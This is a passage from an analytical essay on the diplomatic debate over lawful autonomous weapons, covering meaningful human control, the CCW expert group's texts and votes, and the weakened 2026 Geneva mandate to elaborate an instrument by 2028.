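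Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber, who study military technology, raise the more basic difficulty that control is spread across complex human-machine systems. An engineer chooses the training data, an analyst writes the target profile, a planner draws the search area, and an officer launches the weapon. Each of them controls part of the process, and perhaps none of them understands the whole. Connolly's article is mostly about "the user", which makes the spread of control hard to see. In her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Lucy Suchman extends the idea of meaningful human control beyond military operations to democratic governance.

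Human Rights Watch's partial answer is to add a general duty to maintain control over "the use of force" rather than over a particular system, partly because modern targeting already divides decisions among many people and machines. This duty would stop a government from defending each step separately, but it doesn't establish who is responsible when every step worked as intended and the attack still killed a family.

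### "Appropriate" judgment

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 directive closely follows one from 2012 and covers only the Department of Defense, not the CIA, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The word "appropriate" is attractive because it lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the mission. For example, a crew defending a ship against missiles has less time to decide than one choosing a building to bomb.

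Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it sets a general standard instead of one that changes with context. But Connolly also accepts that control measures vary with context, so the two adjectives are closer in meaning than the argument about them suggests. The difference between "judgment" and "control" matters more. Human Rights Watch points out that control includes both human reasoning and the actions that make a weapon follow human intentions. A commander who thinks hard about an attack and then launches a munition he can neither confine nor recall has exercised judgment but little control.

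### What states kept and what they cut

By 2025 the expert group was using a phrase that combined the two camps' language, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a paper on the "human element" submitted by eleven European states. In September 2025, delegations were still debating what the combined phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

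The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was closer to Connolly's definition than the argument over terms suggests. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It also asked states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out autonomously. People in the chain of command were to understand what the weapon could and couldn't do, and states were to reduce automation bias. States had accepted all of this only provisionally, pending agreement on the whole text.

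The draft was weaker in its legal requirements. It said that states "should" take measures to ensure control, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that observers objected to treating tests and training as recommendations. Some were also uneasy about a provision that a weapon should not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without a human, because that wording seems to allow small changes. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), complained that the draft did not clearly make a lack of control grounds for a ban. It also wanted the group to restore a line from an earlier draft that required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use.

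Some of that language came back during the 2026 talks. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Mexico welcomes the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control. The group cut it again before adopting its final report by consensus in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The group also removed the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, though it doesn't say which of them asked for which deletion.

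The report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and Human Rights Watch doesn't list the limits on time, area and number of attacks among the losses. Predictability is arguably implied anyway, since nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. Losing traceability is more serious because, although a commander doesn't need it to decide whether to launch, investigators may need it to find out why the weapon struck the wrong vehicle.

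States also changed the order of the words. Greece preferred the original phrase but accepted "control and human judgment", saying the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a UN transcript. Türkiye read the text much more narrowly. Another UN transcript records its delegate saying, before the group adopted the report, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Connolly doesn't ask for constant control either, but she does ask for new legal standards, and on Türkiye's reading the report contains none.

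## Binding law or voluntary measures

Türkiye's reading is a mild form of the main argument against a treaty, that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so states should apply it instead of adding to it. Russia and the United States both argue this, but they want slightly different things from the Geneva talks, as do Israel and India.

### Why some states resist

Russia rejects new law most completely. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia's delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no updating. Russia opposes "any artificial prohibitions" on them and deadlines for the talks. The delegate said the weapons could perform much better than human operators and make errors less likely, so diplomats should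 discuss their advantages too. Russia also wants all talks to stay in the CCW's expert group because it includes the key states that develop and use the technology.

States usually apply existing law to a new weapon through a national review. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a weapon to check whether international law would forbid its use. Reviews are more flexible than a treaty, since a reviewer could approve a munition for open desert and refuse it for cities. But each government reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. Reviewers are also limited to existing rules. None specifically forbids striking people on the basis of sensor data, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject an accurate weapon on that ground alone.

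The United States has become more hostile to the UN process. It voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against the one in October 2026. The following month in Geneva, it proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Its best argument is the one Bruun reported, that strict rules could ban accurate weapons that would endanger fewer civilians. Early rules are especially likely to do this because nobody yet knows how accurate the weapons will become.

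Israel also voted against the October 2026 resolution and opposed binding measures at the Geneva conference. Its delegates have told the expert group over the years that autonomous weapons could be more precise and so reduce harm to civilians.

India's position is less clear. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists it with Israel, Russia and the United States as states that have repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty. India voted against the 2023 resolution, abstained in 2024 (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2024) and voted in favour in 2025. But in explaining its 2025 vote, India said it still wanted the CCW to handle the issue, so that military necessity would count alongside humanitarian concerns, and noted that the expert group's mandate left the nature of any instrument open (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*,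 2025).

### The voluntary alternative

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration covers military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that Connolly's treaty would leave out. However, it doesn't prohibit any weapon and isn't legally binding.

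The launch took place in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits also produce non-binding texts. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about one in three attending countries endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. This weakens the case for voluntary measures, because their main supposed advantage is that major powers will accept them. Stop Killer Robots responded by calling for legal safeguards and for the military AI discussed at the summit to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons.

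Connolly responds only briefly to the voluntary approach. In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, she writes that "industry cannot be left to self-regulate" and that powerful states should not be left to "distract the international community" with non-binding principles. The remark about industry mostly doesn't address the position of Russia and the United States, which want governments, not companies, to decide which weapons are lawful. It is a partial objection to national reviews, because reviewers may depend on the manufacturer's test data, but she doesn't discuss reviews in the article.

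Connolly's complaint about distraction looks stronger now than it did in 2024. A declaration can help prepare for a treaty, and a state can support both. But in November 2026 the United States offered guidelines as the alternative to a protocol, with a timetable that would have extended discussions until about 2031.

Connolly says the military benefits are unproven, while the failures of AI in civilian and military use are well documented and fall hardest on marginalised people. Russia's delegate offered no evidence that the weapons reduce errors, so Connolly is right to be sceptical. Still, the benefits might turn out to be real, and a permanent ban on targeting people would apply even then, so the dispute is about who should bear the harm if a judgement about the benefits is wrong.

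### The danger of waiting

Connolly also argues that delay is dangerous. She expects the spread of autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for using force and encourage an arms race, and she warns that armed groups will get them too. She covers this in only a paragraph or so and doesn't explain her reasoning. Presumably the threshold would fall because a government that risks machines instead of its own soldiers will meet less opposition at home when it wants to attack.

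Remotely piloted drones already keep the pilot safe, so autonomy does little to change this. It does add scale and speed. A small team that could fly only a few drones by hand could launch hundreds of autonomous ones. On speed, Connolly quotes the chair's summary of a 2024 conference in Vienna, which warned that weapons valued for their speed may not allow for meaningful human control and could destabilise international security. For example, two navies' automatic systems might start firing at each other before either captain understood what had happened.

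Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. If so, the problem is urgent, but a treaty between states won't deter a gang that assembles a weapon from commercial parts. A treaty could still stop governments from supplying such groups and require governments to prosecute people who build the weapons. Connolly doesn't propose either measure in her article.

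Human-controlled drones are also spreading quickly. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. That is good evidence that cheap weapons spread faster than diplomats can regulate them, but Connolly's treaty would not cover most of those drones.

### How many states want a treaty

Connolly sees a "growing consensus among states" on the need for binding rules. She starts with the joint appeal of October 2023, in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The appeal carried moral weight, but neither official can bind a government.

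She then cites the 152 votes for Resolution 78/241 in December 2023. Governments have voted on the subject every year since:

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | What states asked for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on states' views, and a place on the next agenda |
| December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | "Further exchanges" of no particular kind |
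| October 2026 (committee vote) | 163, 5, 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). None of the first three votes was for a treaty. The United States could support the 2023 resolution because the text called for little more than a report. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 text "extremely disappointing" for leaving out treaty negotiations. The October 2026 resolution came closest to supporting a treaty, though "an instrument" could still mean a document with no legal force.

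Some of the regional declarations Connolly lists are better evidence. Caribbean states resolved to encourage "the pursuit of an international legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations, which is her two-tier approach. In the passages she quotes from the Latin American and West African declarations, states express concern about human control but don't mention a treaty. She also mentions that 144 states attended the Vienna conference, but a state can attend without endorsing anything.

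In April 2025, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), Connolly's former team listed 129 states in favour of a binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided. By September 2026 the number in favour was 130. Connolly is therefore right that most states want a treaty, but that majority had almost stopped growing.

Support for starting negotiations grew much faster. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text at the end of 2025, and 76 by early September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. But some of the 76 had not explicitly backed a legal instrument, so the count is not a direct measure of support for a treaty. The 76 had also endorsed the version of the text that preceded the group's final cuts in September.

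Few countries oppose a legal instrument, but those that do speak often. Of the 26 countries that spoke most at the expert group's March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research found that 13 supported an instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Because the group decides by consensus, those eight can block an instrument even though 130 countries support one.

### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

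In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons the following year. Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the plan allowed 25 days for the talks and did not specify what the protocol should prohibit. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. His reports are partisan, but they give the most detailed account of the conference.

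On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that under this timetable states would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline. It said states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified, because such a mandate would be "a meaningless waste of resources".

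The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, diplomats had expected a fight over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. The United States then proposed five years of talks on guidelines, but most states still wanted a protocol. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure is lower than 130, presumably because many supporters don't belong to the CCW.

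Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal then shrank:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
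3. During the night, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one without that presumption.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

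Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the 2:00 draft, and the head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised any kind of negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for gradually weakening the text earlier, but he doesn't attribute the last two deletions to it. The meeting was closed, so some of this comes from what delegates said in the corridors. According to Løvold, treaty supporters had given up a guarantee of binding rules before Russia made its final objections.

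States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), led with the agreement, while an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), led with the failure to set firm rules.

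### Was it progress?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she accepted that one could take a more pessimistic view. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, describes it in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) as an agreement to start drafting an instrument. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument.

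The word "elaborate" also matters less than the people arguing over it suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty. But that mandate named a convention from the start, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The CCW's new mandate doesn't name a convention or allow votes, so Russia or the United States can still prevent a binding result in 2028. By the standard Stop Killer Robots set before the conference, states should have rejected the mandate.

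### A treaty made elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to make them outside the CCW. Connolly had already urged states in 2024 to "pursue all available approaches". After an earlier failure in Geneva, Amnesty International UK quoted an Amnesty adviser who wanted committed states to follow the example of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

Both of those treaties began because some governments were disappointed with the CCW. In 1996, states agreed only to tighten its rules on mines, so Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately, and they signed it in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

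Supporters reply that a ban can change the behaviour of states that stay out, because it makes the weapon disreputable. India, which has not joined the mine ban treaty, offers some evidence for this. It said in its 2025 statement that it wants to eliminate anti-personnel mines eventually, does not export them, and regularly attends the treaty's meetings as an observer. But the legal duties it describes, such as making its mines detectable, come from the CCW's less strict protocol on mines, which India helped to shape and praises for taking account of states with long borders.

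The precedents have also lost some of their appeal since Connolly wrote. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. A state in their position might be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that Russia was free to use against it.

Another route is the General Assembly, where states can vote. Human Rights Watch prefers it because every UN member can take part. Russia calls parallel talks counterproductive and points out that states outside the CCW may already attend the expert group, although they have no say in its decisions. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. States could do the same with any text the CCW produces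 by 2028, or start sooner with existing drafts.

Voting removes the veto, but a treaty still binds only the states that join it. Willing states could adopt in full Connolly's ban on targeting people, which Russia or the United States would probably never allow in the CCW, but some of the armies most likely to use such weapons would remain free to do so. Connolly doesn't address this trade-off in her article. Stop Killer Robots wrote in late 2025 that achieving a binding instrument was "ultimately more important than the forum", but this concerns where states should negotiate, not which states would join.
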